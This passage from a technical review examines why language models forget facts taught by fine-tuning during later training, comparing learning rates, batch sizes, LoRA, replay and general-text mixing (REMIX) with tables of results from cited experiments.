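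A heavily trained model might have no spare capacity, so later training would have to overwrite something. Even then, there is little reason to expect it to overwrite the taught facts in particular. Suppose that 2,000 new facts of 100 bits each overwrite random information in a full model that stores 16 billion bits in eight billion weights. They replace 200,000 bits, or one in 80,000. If the model also holds 2,000 taught facts of the same size, it should lose two or three bits of them, which would damage at most a few facts. But in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, training on a similar number of LAMA facts made Llama lose more than 95% of its TriviaQA answers.

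The loss must therefore come mainly from interference. Gradient descent doesn't confine new facts to unused capacity, so a model can forget even when it has plenty of capacity left.

Experiments by O'Neill and colleagues support this conclusion at an even smaller scale. At the same allowance per fact, their twenty facts need only 2,000 bits, which is negligible in a four-billion-weight model. Accuracy on the first nineteen facts was 1% when they taught every fact by repetition and 46% when they used varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. The model had the same capacity each time, so limited capacity can't explain the difference. Even with varied examples, learning the twenty facts lowered the model's average accuracy on unrelated benchmark questions from 81.0% to 62.3%.

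Capacity could matter for much larger collections of facts or much smaller models. A seven-billion-weight model with 1% of its capacity free has room for about 1.4 million facts of 100 bits each. In the six-million-weight model that Marek and colleagues filled with English, 5,000 such facts would take up about 4% of the total capacity.

Size might still affect retention by changing how much interference occurs. Kaplan and colleagues found that partly known facts were especially vulnerable in models of several sizes, so a larger model might retain more if the same training fixes a fact more firmly in its weights. Few studies have tested this with facts taught by fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues found that fabricated facts persisted in models with 128 million to 24 billion weights, but this doesn't establish that larger models keep them longer. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models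 had a higher forgetting baseline, the level at which recall stops falling, but their measure also reflected general skill at predicting text.

In a direct test, researchers would teach the same invented facts to several sizes of one model family until each size gave the answers the same log probability. They would then train every model on the same later data to the same loss, and subtract from each model's score the score of a same-size control that was never taught the facts. Without such results, there is little reason to choose a larger model just to protect a few thousand facts. There is better evidence for changing the later data. In a model of fixed size, O'Neill and colleagues raised accuracy on earlier facts by about 38 percentage points just by teaching the later facts with varied examples instead of repetition.

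## Learning rate and the size of the weight change

Later training can erase a taught fact even when the model has plenty of spare capacity, so forgetting depends a lot on how the weights change. In most experiments, a lower learning rate in the later stage causes less forgetting, even when training continues until the model has learned the new data as well as it would at a higher rate. Nearly all of this evidence concerns general skills or pretraining text rather than facts taught by fine-tuning.

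### Lower rates at the same final loss

In their English-to-Spanish experiment, Marek and colleagues varied the fine-tuning rate for models with six million weights and the same starting loss on English. Lower rates caused less forgetting. This cannot be explained by the models learning less Spanish at lower rates, because they stopped every run at the same loss on Spanish.

The benefit shrank as the rate fell. Once the steps are small enough, the weights follow almost the same path whatever the rate, and halving the rate just doubles the number of steps. Moving from a high rate to a moderate one can therefore protect old knowledge, while moving from a low rate to a very low one mostly adds to the cost. (Marek and colleagues could use high rates without much forgetting when they replayed general text.)

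Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same pattern in four models with a billion weights each. They fine-tuned the models on chat data and tested them on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates scored lower. The comparison uses loss on the training data, so it doesn't show which rate gives the best chat model.

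The trade can be very favourable. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned three models on medical calculations at learning rates of one millionth and five millionths. They kept the checkpoint with the best medical score from each run, then tested it on following instructions, school mathematics and programming. The table gives percentage scores:

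| Model | Medical, low rate | Medical, high rate | General, low rate | General, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| *Average* | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, the lower rate cost 2.4 points on the medical task and saved 31 points of general ability.

### Why larger steps do more damage

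Rofin and colleagues attribute the difference to feature drift, the change in a model's internal representations of text. To measure it, they found the main directions in which these representations vary before and after fine-tuning, then calculated the average angle between the two sets of directions. An angle of zero means that fine-tuning did not change those directions. At the same training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles.

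They then tested weights partway between the start and end of each of the first 100 fine-tuning steps. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance travelled, but the loss fell by less and less. A longer step therefore causes more drift for the same reduction in loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short step lowers the loss by 0.010 and turns the features by 1 unit, while a step four times as long lowers the loss by only 0.025 and turns them by 4 units. Lowering the loss by 0.1 then takes ten short steps, which turn the features by 10 units in total, or four long ones, which turn them by 16. These totals assume that each step turns the features further in the same direction.

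Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove an upper limit on the rise in the loss on old data:

rise in old loss ≤ *k*₁Δ + *k*₂Δ²λ

Here Δ is the improvement on the new data, λ is the size of each step, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term. The first term depends on how much the model learns, so the limit allows some forgetting no matter how small the steps are. This agrees with the diminishing returns in the Spanish experiment, although an upper limit doesn't determine how much a model will forget.

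In the same analysis, the largest safe step for a fixed tolerance of forgetting is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens per example to which the model assigns very low probability. Four times as many of these tokens would halve the safe step. In one of the paper's experiments, models learned to classify products from labels alone, without written reasoning, and the higher learning rate did about as well as the lower one. New names and facts contain many unlikely tokens, so a later training stage on them probably needs a lower rate than one on familiar material.

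The total distance that the weights move is a poor warning sign of forgetting. In the experiments in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, several measures of that distance were similar in runs with and without catastrophic forgetting. The training loss did not reveal the forgetting either, so developers have to test the old knowledge directly.

### How pretraining makes a model fragile

The learning rate at the end of pretraining may have the opposite effect, with lower rates leading to more forgetting later. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves in its steepest direction. Suppose the loss is ½*hw*², where *w* is a weight's distance from its best value and *h* is the sharpness. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies *w* by 1 − η*h*, so the weight gets closer to its best value only if η*h* is less than 2. Above that,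 each step overshoots by more than the last.

Sharpness tends to rise during training until it approaches this limit of 2/η. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which raises the limit and allows the model to become sharper. The same weight change then does more damage in later training.

Computing sharpness exactly is impractical for large models, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it by adding a little random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. They tested checkpoints from five models. Two of these, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. Their sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. When the researchers fine-tuned the SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each, forgetting also jumped at the point where the pretraining rate had started to fall.

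Rofin and colleagues tested the link directly but did not confirm it. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness followed a similar course in both runs and seemed to fall slightly. They suspect that 2,000 steps were too few or that the switch to different pretraining data affected the result.

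The Spanish experiment gives separate evidence that the pretraining rate affects forgetting. Models that reached the same English loss at a higher pretraining rate forgot less when they learned Spanish. But Marek and colleagues left out their usual learning-rate decay in these runs, so the result doesn't show that decay is responsible.

The learning rate probably explains why some facts fade more slowly in late checkpoints, even if those checkpoints are more fragile. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the 7-billion-weight OLMo model had a lower decay constant at its latest checkpoint than at its earliest in four of the six combinations of passage and question. Chang and colleagues restored the original training schedule, so the late checkpoint continued at a lower rate, whereas Rofin and colleagues compared checkpoints at the same fine-tuning rate. A fact taught to a finished model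 is not protected in this way if the next stage starts again at a high rate.

### When a low rate learns too little

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* that keeping the learning rate low throughout training can leave the new material only partly learned. They taught two models facts about 200 invented authors and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. They measured forgetting as the average change in score on four general benchmarks. They compared a fixed low rate with standard fine-tuning, LoRA, and their own schedule, FINCH, which adjusts the rate to the current loss.

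| Method | Qwen3-4B, facts | Qwen3-4B, general | Llama-3-8B, facts | Llama-3-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Low rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Standard | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The low learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, but Qwen gained only 41% as much as it did with standard training, and Llama 55%. With FINCH, both models learned about as much as with standard training and lost very little general ability.

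FINCH starts from a limit on how much one training step can change the model's predictions on old text. The gradient can be no larger than a constant times the square root of the loss on the current batch, so for small steps

rise in old loss per step ≤ constant × η√(current loss)

FINCH keeps the right-hand side steady by making the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the loss. The rate is half its base value when the loss is 4 and twice its base value when the loss is 0.25, subject to a fixed maximum. Prashant and colleagues use a running average of the loss because the loss on a single batch is noisy.

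The schedule sets the lowest learning rate at the start of a new task, when the loss is usually highest. That might help with the kind of early collapse that Zucchet and colleagues saw. The limit also covers any old text, including taught facts, but nobody knows the size of the constant, and the permitted damage adds up with every step. The invented facts in these experiments were the new material, so the results don't show how well such facts survive a later stage that uses FINCH.

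It is also unclear whether the low-rate runs would have caught up with more training. Prashant and colleagues compared the best checkpoint from each method, not checkpoints with equal loss. If the pattern in the Spanish experiment holds, a run at one-fifth the learning rate needs five times as many steps. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* reports that a third pass through the data at low rates improved scores slightly but did not match the best results at higher rates. However, a third pass adds only 50% more steps, far fewer than that pattern would require.

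The training material may explain why Lin and colleagues lost so little by using a low learning rate. Their models could already predict most words in the medical solutions easily, whereas the biography of an invented author is full of names and details that a model cannot guess.

### Batch size

The batch size is the number of examples averaged over in each training step. Chang and colleagues compared batches of 2,048 and 128 sequences in OLMo's pretraining and found that larger batches made the model more resistant to forgetting newly learned facts, possibly because averaging over more text makes each step depend less on the peculiarities of a few sequences. A step with the smaller batch also covers a sixteenth as much text, so a forgetting curve plotted against steps can look quite different from one plotted against tokens.

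For fine-tuning, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* supports smaller batches, provided the learning rate is low. With the number of passes through the data fixed, models trained with a batch size of 16 generally learned the new task about as well as those trained with 32 or 64, or better, without extra forgetting. Low learning rates worked better with smaller batches, possibly because smaller batches allow more steps in the same number of passes. A developer who changes the batch size should therefore retune the learning rate. These findings don't contradict the OLMo result, because the two experiments differ in the kind of training, the range of batch sizes and the knowledge at risk.

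### Training fewer weights

Another way to limit the change is to train fewer weights, though this doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. LoRA replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + γ*BA*, where *A* and *B* are the small added matrices and γ is a scaling factor. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 16 trains 131,072 weights instead of 16.8 million, but the product *BA* can still alter every entry of the matrix the model uses.

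Kalajdzievski fitted a formula for forgetting to runs with LoRA ranks from 8 to 256:

forgetting = *s* − *c*[(*a*/*P*)^α + (*b*/*N*)^β]^ρ

*P* is the number of trained weights, *N* is the number of steps, and the other letters are fitted constants. Forgetting rises with both *P* and *N* towards a ceiling, *s*. The published exponents for instruction data imply that doubling the number of trained weights closes at most 17% of the gap to the ceiling, while doubling the number of steps closes at most 54%. For news articles, the figures are 21% and 42%. The runs lasted only 260 steps. The formula has no term for the learning rate, so it can't predict how changing the learning rate would affect forgetting.

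In these runs, even the smallest LoRA made Llama 2 refuse fewer harmful requests. The model refused 32 of 50 before fine-tuning, 24 after training on news, and 16 after training on instructions. Forgetting increased as the loss on the new data fell, so a smaller LoRA seems to forget less mainly because it learns less.

Other groups' results with LoRA are mixed. In the experiment with invented authors, LoRA learned nearly as much as standard training and forgot somewhat less. At the higher learning rate in the medical experiment, the two Qwen models trained with LoRA kept general scores of 56.7% and 75.7%, far above those from standard training, but scored only 17.3% and 23.7% on the medical task. Gemma's general score with LoRA was 12.4% at both learning rates, which suggests a fault in the runs or the scoring.

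Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less than standard training and also forgot more, contrary to the usual claim that it forgets less. They used the same low learning rate for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage because it often needs a higher one. Even so, the result shows that a method that learns less does not always forget less.

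If a developer uses LoRA for the later training and stores the adapter separately, removing the adapter restores the original weights exactly, including any fact taught in them. The model can still forget the fact while the adapter is in use.

### Evidence from material taught by fine-tuning

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* provides the closest test of how the learning rate affects something taught in an earlier stage. The researchers trained a Qwen model first on chemistry questions and then on using software tools. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 32, the second stage brought tool use to 64.3% but caused catastrophic forgetting of the chemistry. When they changed only the second-stage settings, to a rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, the model learned to use the tools and kept most of its chemistry. The chemistry training probably taught a mixture of facts, reasoning and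 answer format, so the result may not fully apply to isolated facts.

In Chen and colleagues' factoid experiments, Mistral had a much lower learning rate than Llama. After training on chat, code and mathematics, Mistral kept more of its PopQA answers than Llama did, but fewer of the random codes. A low learning rate is therefore not enough to protect every kind of fact.

### Comparing two later runs

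*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* also compares two runs on the tool-use data alone, starting from the same Qwen model. They finished with nearly the same score on the new task:

| | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Batch size | 16 | 64 |
| Steps, approximately | 506 | 126 |
| Tool use (41.2% before) | 66.3% | 67.4% |
| Following instructions (73.3% before) | 69.9% | 40.1% |
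| MMLU exam questions (71.8% before) | 71.6% | 70.5% |

The step counts come from two passes through 4,046 examples. The low-rate run took four times as many steps, each at a fifth of the rate, so the rate multiplied by the number of steps was similar in both runs. The low-rate run scored one point lower on tool use but about 30 points higher on following instructions. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, hardly differed. Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss damage that appears when a model has to write its own answer, so a test of taught facts should include open questions.

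Those runs had similar scores, but not necessarily the same loss. Even in a model with two weights, two runs can reach the same loss and still forget very different amounts. Let *x* and *y* be the distances of the first and second weights from their best values for the new data, and let the loss on the new data be 0.5*x*² + 5*y*². Both distances start at 1, so the loss starts at 5.5. As in the earlier example, the loss on the Oldquist fact is twice the square of the distance the first weight has moved.

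Each step multiplies *x* by 1 − η and *y* by 1 − 10η. If every run stops as soon as the loss on the new data is below 0.42, the results are:

| Learning rate | Steps | Loss on new data | First weight moved | Loss on old fact | Probability of Tarvik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.69 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 0.005 | 40 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 94% |

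The sharpness here is 10, so a learning rate of 0.19 is just below the limit of 0.2. The second weight keeps overshooting, from 1 to −0.9 to 0.81 and so on, and its share of the loss falls slowly. Meanwhile, the first weight moves almost all the way to its new value, and the model loses the fact. At a rate of 0.01, the second weight settles while the first moves far less. Halving the rate again doubles the number of steps without preserving any more of the fact.

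The example is simpler than a real model in two ways. First, a rate of 0.1 would do even better in the example because it corrects the second weight in a single step, but no single rate can do that for the many different curvatures in a language model. Second, if all the example's runs continued until the new loss was close to zero, they would end at the same point, with the probability of Tarvik down to 14%. A language model usually has many ways to fit the new data, so its runs may end at different points. Still, the example is a reason to stop the later stage once the model has learned the new task well enough.

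To make this comparison on a real model, a developer can start two later training runs from the same checkpoint with different learning rates and save checkpoints often. The fair test is to compare how well the two models recall the taught facts when they have the same loss on held-out examples of the new task, even if one run needed several times as many steps to reach that loss.

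## Replaying old facts and mixing in general text

A developer can also protect taught facts by adding to the training data. One remedy is to replay some of the facts during the later stage. Another is to mix in general text, the kind of web text the model was pretrained on. A third is to add text unrelated to either stage, such as strings of random words, usually while the model is first learning the facts. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, replaying facts gave good protection when the later training was on mathematics but little when it was on new facts. General text gave good protection against training on new facts but little against mathematics.

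### Replaying some of the taught facts

Chen and colleagues added 1%, 5% or 10% of the 2,000 taught facts (20, 100 or 200 of them) to each later dataset. The table gives the percentage of all 2,000 that Llama-3-8B still answered correctly:

| Taught facts | Replayed | GSM8K | MATH | EvolCode | APPS | UltraChat | LAMA | EntityQuestions | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | 0% | 26.4 | 27.5 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 66.7 | 2.2 | 17.5 | 34.1 |
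| | 1% | 71.0 | 69.7 | 73.2 | 73.8 | 81.9 | 13.7 | 37.1 | 54.2 |
| | 5% | 77.0 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 88.9 | 6.3 | 45.8 | 72.6 |
| | 10% | 80.3 | 85.0 | 76.5 | 86.7 | 91.1 | 13.2 | 33.3 | 78.2 |
| PopQA | 0% | 33.6 | 93.5 | 80.5 | 63.2 | 53.7 | 15.7 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| | 1% | 94.4 | 95.1 | 95.7 | 90.8 | 87.6 | 12.0 | 66.0 | 75.3 |
| | 5% | 95.9 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 95.3 | 27.4 | 64.4 | 84.5 |
| | 10% | 96.1 | 96.0 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 64.0 | 83.8 |
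| TriviaQA | 0% | 57.6 | 91.0 | 59.5 | 75.6 | 73.5 | 7.8 | 48.4 | 76.8 |
| | 1% | 66.8 | 90.6 | 93.3 | 74.2 | 84.0 | 7.5 | 51.8 | 72.0 |
| | 5% | 88.9 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 25.7 | 57.0 | 77.8 |
| | 10% | 93.0 | 95.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 93.0 | 34.9 | 57.9 | 80.7 |

Replaying twenty facts raised PopQA accuracy after training on GSM8K from 33.6% to 94.4%. The twenty facts themselves account for at most one of those 61 percentage points. The rest of the gain came from about 1,200 other facts that the model did not see again and would otherwise have failed to give.

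Replay helped much less when the later data contained new facts. Even replaying 200 facts raised TriviaQA accuracy after training on LAMA only from 7.8% to 34.9%, and that score includes the replayed facts. If the model got all 200 right, its accuracy on the rest was only 28%. Under the same assumption, its accuracy on the unreplayed PopQA facts after training on EntityQuestions was 60%, slightly below the 64.3% without replay.

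A replayed fact can protect another fact only through weights that matter to both. In the earlier two-weight example, the loss on the Oldquist fact is twice the square of the distance that the first weight has moved. Suppose the loss on the later data is lowest when that weight has moved one unit, and is otherwise half the square of the remaining distance. Without replay, the weight moves the full unit and the probability of Tarvik falls to 14%. If the Oldquist fact makes up 10% of the training loss, the weight settles at 0.69 and the probability is 38%. At 50%, it settles at 0.2 and the probability is 92%. Replaying a fact that depends only on the second weight would not protect the Oldquist fact, because the first weight would still move the full unit.

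The PopQA facts do share a question format and short answers. Training on GSM8K may have taught the model to reply with a calculation, and twenty short answers could be enough to prevent that. LAMA's answers are short too, so the damage there probably affects the individual associations, which the model has to relearn one at a time. This is an inference from the pattern in the table, since Chen and colleagues did not classify the wrong answers.

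They conclude from the successful cases that the unreplayed facts were still stored in the weights and the model had failed to retrieve them. That is certainly true of the models trained with replay, but less certain for those trained without it, because replay ran throughout the later stage and may have prevented the damage instead of undoing it. A better test would finish the later stage without replay, train briefly on twenty facts, and check whether the model could then recall the other 1,980.

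### Why a small sample may not be enough

Work on image classifiers may explain why partial replay often falls short. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained networks on a series of image tasks while replaying a stored sample of old images (a replay buffer). A small buffer kept the old classes distinct in the network's internal features, so a simple new classifier trained on those features could still tell them apart. The network's own answers were much worse, and the gap closed only when the buffer held nearly all of the old data.

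Many different boundaries between two classes will fit a few stored images perfectly, and most of them misclassify other images. Lanzillotta and colleagues found a much smaller gap in networks with a separate output layer for each task, but a language model has a single output layer for everything. Isolated facts should also be harder to protect than image classes, because images of the same class resemble each other, while knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help predict another's.

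Replaying from the whole set of old facts is safer, but it doesn't prevent all forgetting. While teaching a model about 4,000 new people, Zucchet and colleagues replayed examples drawn from all 64,000 people it had learned about in pretraining. Replay reduced how much the model had forgotten by the end, but recall of old facts still dropped sharply at the start. A test in the first few hundred steps may therefore show a sharp drop even when replay will reduce forgetting in the end.

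*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer replay over penalties on weight changes. For a simplified one-layer language model, they derive that such penalties change only how fast the model forgets, while replay changes where training ends up. This result depends on their assumptions. In the two-weight example, a permanent penalty on moving the first weight would also change where training ends up, because the weight would not move as far.

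### Random words first, general text later

Chen and colleagues also tried protecting the facts without replaying any of them, using a method they call REMIX (random and generic data mixing). In the first stage, they add two exercises for every fact, each asking the model to repeat 50 words drawn at random from a dictionary list. In the later stage, they add two passages of general text for every new example, and the model has to continue each passage from its opening. The passages come from Knowledge Pile, a collection of informative web text, and have almost no overlap with the taught facts.

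The researchers tested each ingredient in each stage. These are the average percentages of taught facts that Llama retained after later training on new facts and on other data (chat, code and mathematics):

| Added text | Codes, new facts | Codes, other data | PopQA, new facts | PopQA, other data | TriviaQA, new facts | TriviaQA, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 38.9 | 47.0 | 58.4 | 39.8 | 57.9 |
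| Random words, first stage | 28.8 | 77.9 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 51.0 | 68.3 |
| General text, first stage | 8.4 | 52.2 | 17.5 | 82.2 | 8.8 | 77.8 |
| Random words, later stage | 2.1 | 28.8 | 31.2 | 65.6 | 22.3 | 60.6 |
| General text, later stage | 27.8 | 29.8 | 86.4 | 72.2 | 90.6 | 56.3 |
| Random words first, general text later | 53.2 | 60.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 | 88.9 | 62.0 |

When the later stage taught new facts, mixing in general text raised TriviaQA retention from 39.8% to 90.6%. The choice of general text doesn't seem to matter much, since scientific papers and ordinary web pages protected the codes about as well as Knowledge Pile did. Diluting the new facts doesn't fully explain the benefit, because mixing in random words dilutes them equally but made forgetting worse.

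Mixing general text into the first stage helped or hurt retention depending on the later training data. It raised TriviaQA retention from 57.9% to 77.8% when the later data were chat, code or mathematics, but lowered it from 39.8% to 8.8% when they were new facts. The same reversal occurred with PopQA and the codes. Chen and colleagues don't explain it, so adding general text to the first stage is risky if you don't know what the model will learn later.

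They recommend using random words in the first stage and general text in the later one, but this combination works best only when new facts follow codes. When new facts follow PopQA or TriviaQA, general text in the later stage alone does slightly better. When the later training is on chat, code or mathematics, adding text only in the first stage works better for all three sets.

The averages also hide how differently replay and general text behave. This table compares replaying 10% of the facts with adding only general text in the later stage:

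| Taught facts | LAMA, facts replayed | LAMA, general text | GSM8K, facts replayed | GSM8K, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | 13.2 | 40.0 | 80.3 | 12.8 |
| PopQA | 46.6 | 90.8 | 96.1 | 25.9 |
| TriviaQA | 34.9 | 90.1 | 93.0 | 2.8 |

The two experiments had different baselines for TriviaQA after GSM8K (57.6% and 9.4%), but this explains only about half of the gap. LAMA and GSM8K probably harm the model in different ways, so a developer who expects both kinds of later data has good reason to use both remedies. These experiments did not test the two together.

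Mixing also helped less when there was little forgetting to prevent. With Mistral, which trained at a lower learning rate, REMIX raised retention of the codes after training on new facts from 15.0% to 43.5%, but it slightly lowered TriviaQA retention, from 83.2% to 80.5%. After training on MATH, it lowered TriviaQA retention from 99.0% to 91.1%.

Adding general text can also make a model forget facts it knew before any fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tested Llama on PopQA questions whose answers it originally knew. When they trained it directly on LAMA, adding general text raised accuracy on these questions from 27.3% to 56.0%. But adding it lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 15.8% when they trained on UltraChat instead, and from 18.3% to 4.8% when they trained on MATH. A developer who adds general text should therefore test older knowledge as well as the taught facts.

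### REMIX against other methods

Chen and colleagues compared REMIX with methods that need no extra text. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how important each weight is and penalises changes to the important ones. Behaviour regularisation penalises changes in the model's predictions. The third method trains LoRA matrices instead of the full weights. These are average retention figures after LAMA, EntityQuestions and WebQA, with 10% replay added from the separate replay experiment:

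| Method | Codes | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 17.8 | 46.0 | 37.8 |
| EWC | 27.0 | 52.1 | 48.9 |
| Behaviour regularisation | 17.5 | 40.7 | 38.9 |
| Replay of 10% of the facts | 41.6 | 64.8 | 57.8 |
| LoRA | 57.8 | 82.4 | 83.4 |
| REMIX | 67.4 | 85.7 | 88.4 |

REMIX easily beats both penalties, but the comparison may be unfair to them. EWC is meant to protect weights that matter for the old task, but these runs estimated importance from the current training batch. The other penalty kept the model close to what the paper calls the original reference model. If that means the model before the first stage, the penalty would have pulled the model back towards its state before it learned the facts.

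LoRA is a much stronger alternative. It comes within about five points of REMIX on PopQA and TriviaQA without tripling the number of training examples.

### Where the facts sit, and the gradient argument

To find out why mixing works, Chen and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into a ranking of possible next words, as if that layer were the last. They recorded the first layer at which the correct word reached the top ten. With REMIX, the average layer across 100 examples fell from 23.5 to 22.1 for PopQA, from 24.2 to 22.6 for TriviaQA, and from 26.8 to 25.9 for the codes. They conclude that robust facts sit in earlier layers and are spread over more of them.

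The shift to earlier layers is small, and the evidence for a wider spread is weak. The standard deviation barely changed for PopQA (5.1 and 5.0) and TriviaQA (4.7 and 5.0). It clearly increased only for the codes, from 15.9 to 21.6, but those figures can't be standard deviations of ordinary layer numbers. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so layer numbers averaging 26.8 can't have a standard deviation above about 12. The researchers' normalisation may have changed the scale. The models with REMIX also gave many more correct answers, so the correct word may have appeared earlier simply because the model gave it a higher probability.

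Chen and colleagues also explain REMIX through the gradient condition for interference. They argue that mixing data during the first stage brings the model to weights where the old and new gradients oppose each other less, and that mixing during the later stage turns the new gradient towards the old one.

This can't be the main explanation, because the old gradient had almost vanished by the end of the first stage, so its direction hardly mattered. For a one-word answer in most of the fact sets, the gradient with respect to the answer's score was at most about 0.0001, compared with 0.99 for an answer that starts at a probability of 1%. The paper's formal derivation treats each stage as a single step, and the benefit of first-stage mixing in it comes from a term that is no larger, in powers of the learning rate, than others that are left out.

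They expected mixing in general text during the later stage to help most when forgetting is severe. This held for LAMA but not for GSM8K, where TriviaQA retention was 2.8% with general text and 9.4% without it.

The curvature of the loss explains replay better. A replayed fact has no effect on the weights while its loss is zero, but as soon as the later data move the weights away, its loss rises and its gradient moves them back. General text may similarly limit changes to weights that it shares with the facts, though this is a conjecture.

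Part of the benefit of random words may simply be that they kept the model able to learn from further training. Llama learned only 5.4% of the APPS programming problems after memorising the codes by themselves, but 98.1% when random words had accompanied the codes. Memorising only codes seems to have left the model in a poor state for any further training.

### One percent of pretraining text

For general knowledge, a much smaller dose of general text can make a large difference. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned five sizes of model on twelve kinds of text, replacing up to 5% of the training data with fresh pretraining text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the pretraining text and fitted this formula:

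loss after = loss before + *A* *D*^β / ((1 + *Bp*)*N*)^α + *E*

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of fine-tuning tokens available and *p* is the share of pretraining text. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. One of them, *B*, measures how effective the pretraining text is. Forgetting increases with *D* and decreases with *N*. In the formula, adding a share *p* of pretraining text has the same effect as multiplying *N* by 1 + *Bp*.

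For scientific papers from arXiv, *A* is 1,523, *B* is 544, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and *E* is 0.06. With 41 million weights and 30 million fine-tuning tokens, a model's pretraining loss should then rise by about 0.68 if no pretraining text is mixed in and by about 0.22 if 1% is. Both figures include the constant *E*, which Bethune and colleagues attribute to the fine-tuning learning rate. That rate was higher than at the end of pretraining and undid some of the final refinement.

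Their constants imply that 1% removes about 96% of the part that depends on *p* for synthetic mathematics problems, 75% for arXiv and only about half for Wikipedia, so their claim that 1% prevents forgetting is too strong. Wikipedia resembles the pretraining text, so there was less forgetting to prevent.

A developer needs little pretraining text for this. In one run, the best checkpoint had seen only about 600,000 tokens of it. But the text has to be varied. When the researchers repeated a small set of text many times in a long run, the model overfitted to it and forgetting got worse.

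Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing in general text can help a model learn the new material, especially when that material is rare in pretraining. In their best case with small models, fine-tuning with general text was as effective as fine-tuning without it on 1.87 times as much new data. Mixing requires more computation, because if half the steps use general text, training on the same amount of new data takes twice as many steps.

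These results don't show that 1% of pretraining text protects taught facts, because neither study tested such facts and the text doesn't contain them. Chen and colleagues got their large gains when general text made up two thirds of the training examples.

### Replay that the model writes itself

Developers often don't have the pretraining data, but a language model can generate similar text. Marek and colleagues save a frozen copy of the model before the later stage and let it write freely. While the model learns the new data, a penalty like the one in self-distillation keeps its predictions on this text close to the copy's. The total loss is

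loss on the new data + λ × KL divergence on the generated text

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the frozen copy gives each possible next word a probability *p* and the current model gives it *q*, the divergence is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all the words. It is zero when the two agree. If the copy gives Tarvik 90% and another town 10%, and the current model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

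The ordinary next-word loss on generated text has the same average effect as the KL penalty but is noisier, because it counts only the word the copy sampled as correct. When a model with 205 million weights was trained on mathematics, the KL penalty prevented forgetting slightly better than the ordinary loss, and generated text worked as well as real pretraining text.

The choice mattered more when Marek and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing hardware. Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data, so they substituted text from another model's training set. With the KL penalty, the substitute almost eliminated forgetting. With the ordinary loss, it caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model was also learning unfamiliar text. Even self-generated replay can't preserve everything in a model with too little spare capacity.

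A penalty of this kind protects only what the replayed text exercises. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three chat models on about 9,600 questions and answers containing new facts, and compared different texts for the penalty. Forgetting here is the average drop on five general benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Text used for the penalty | New facts learned | Forgetting |
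|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| Answers in the new data | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Text the model wrote without a prompt | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| The model's answers to general instructions | 15.5 | 2.4 |

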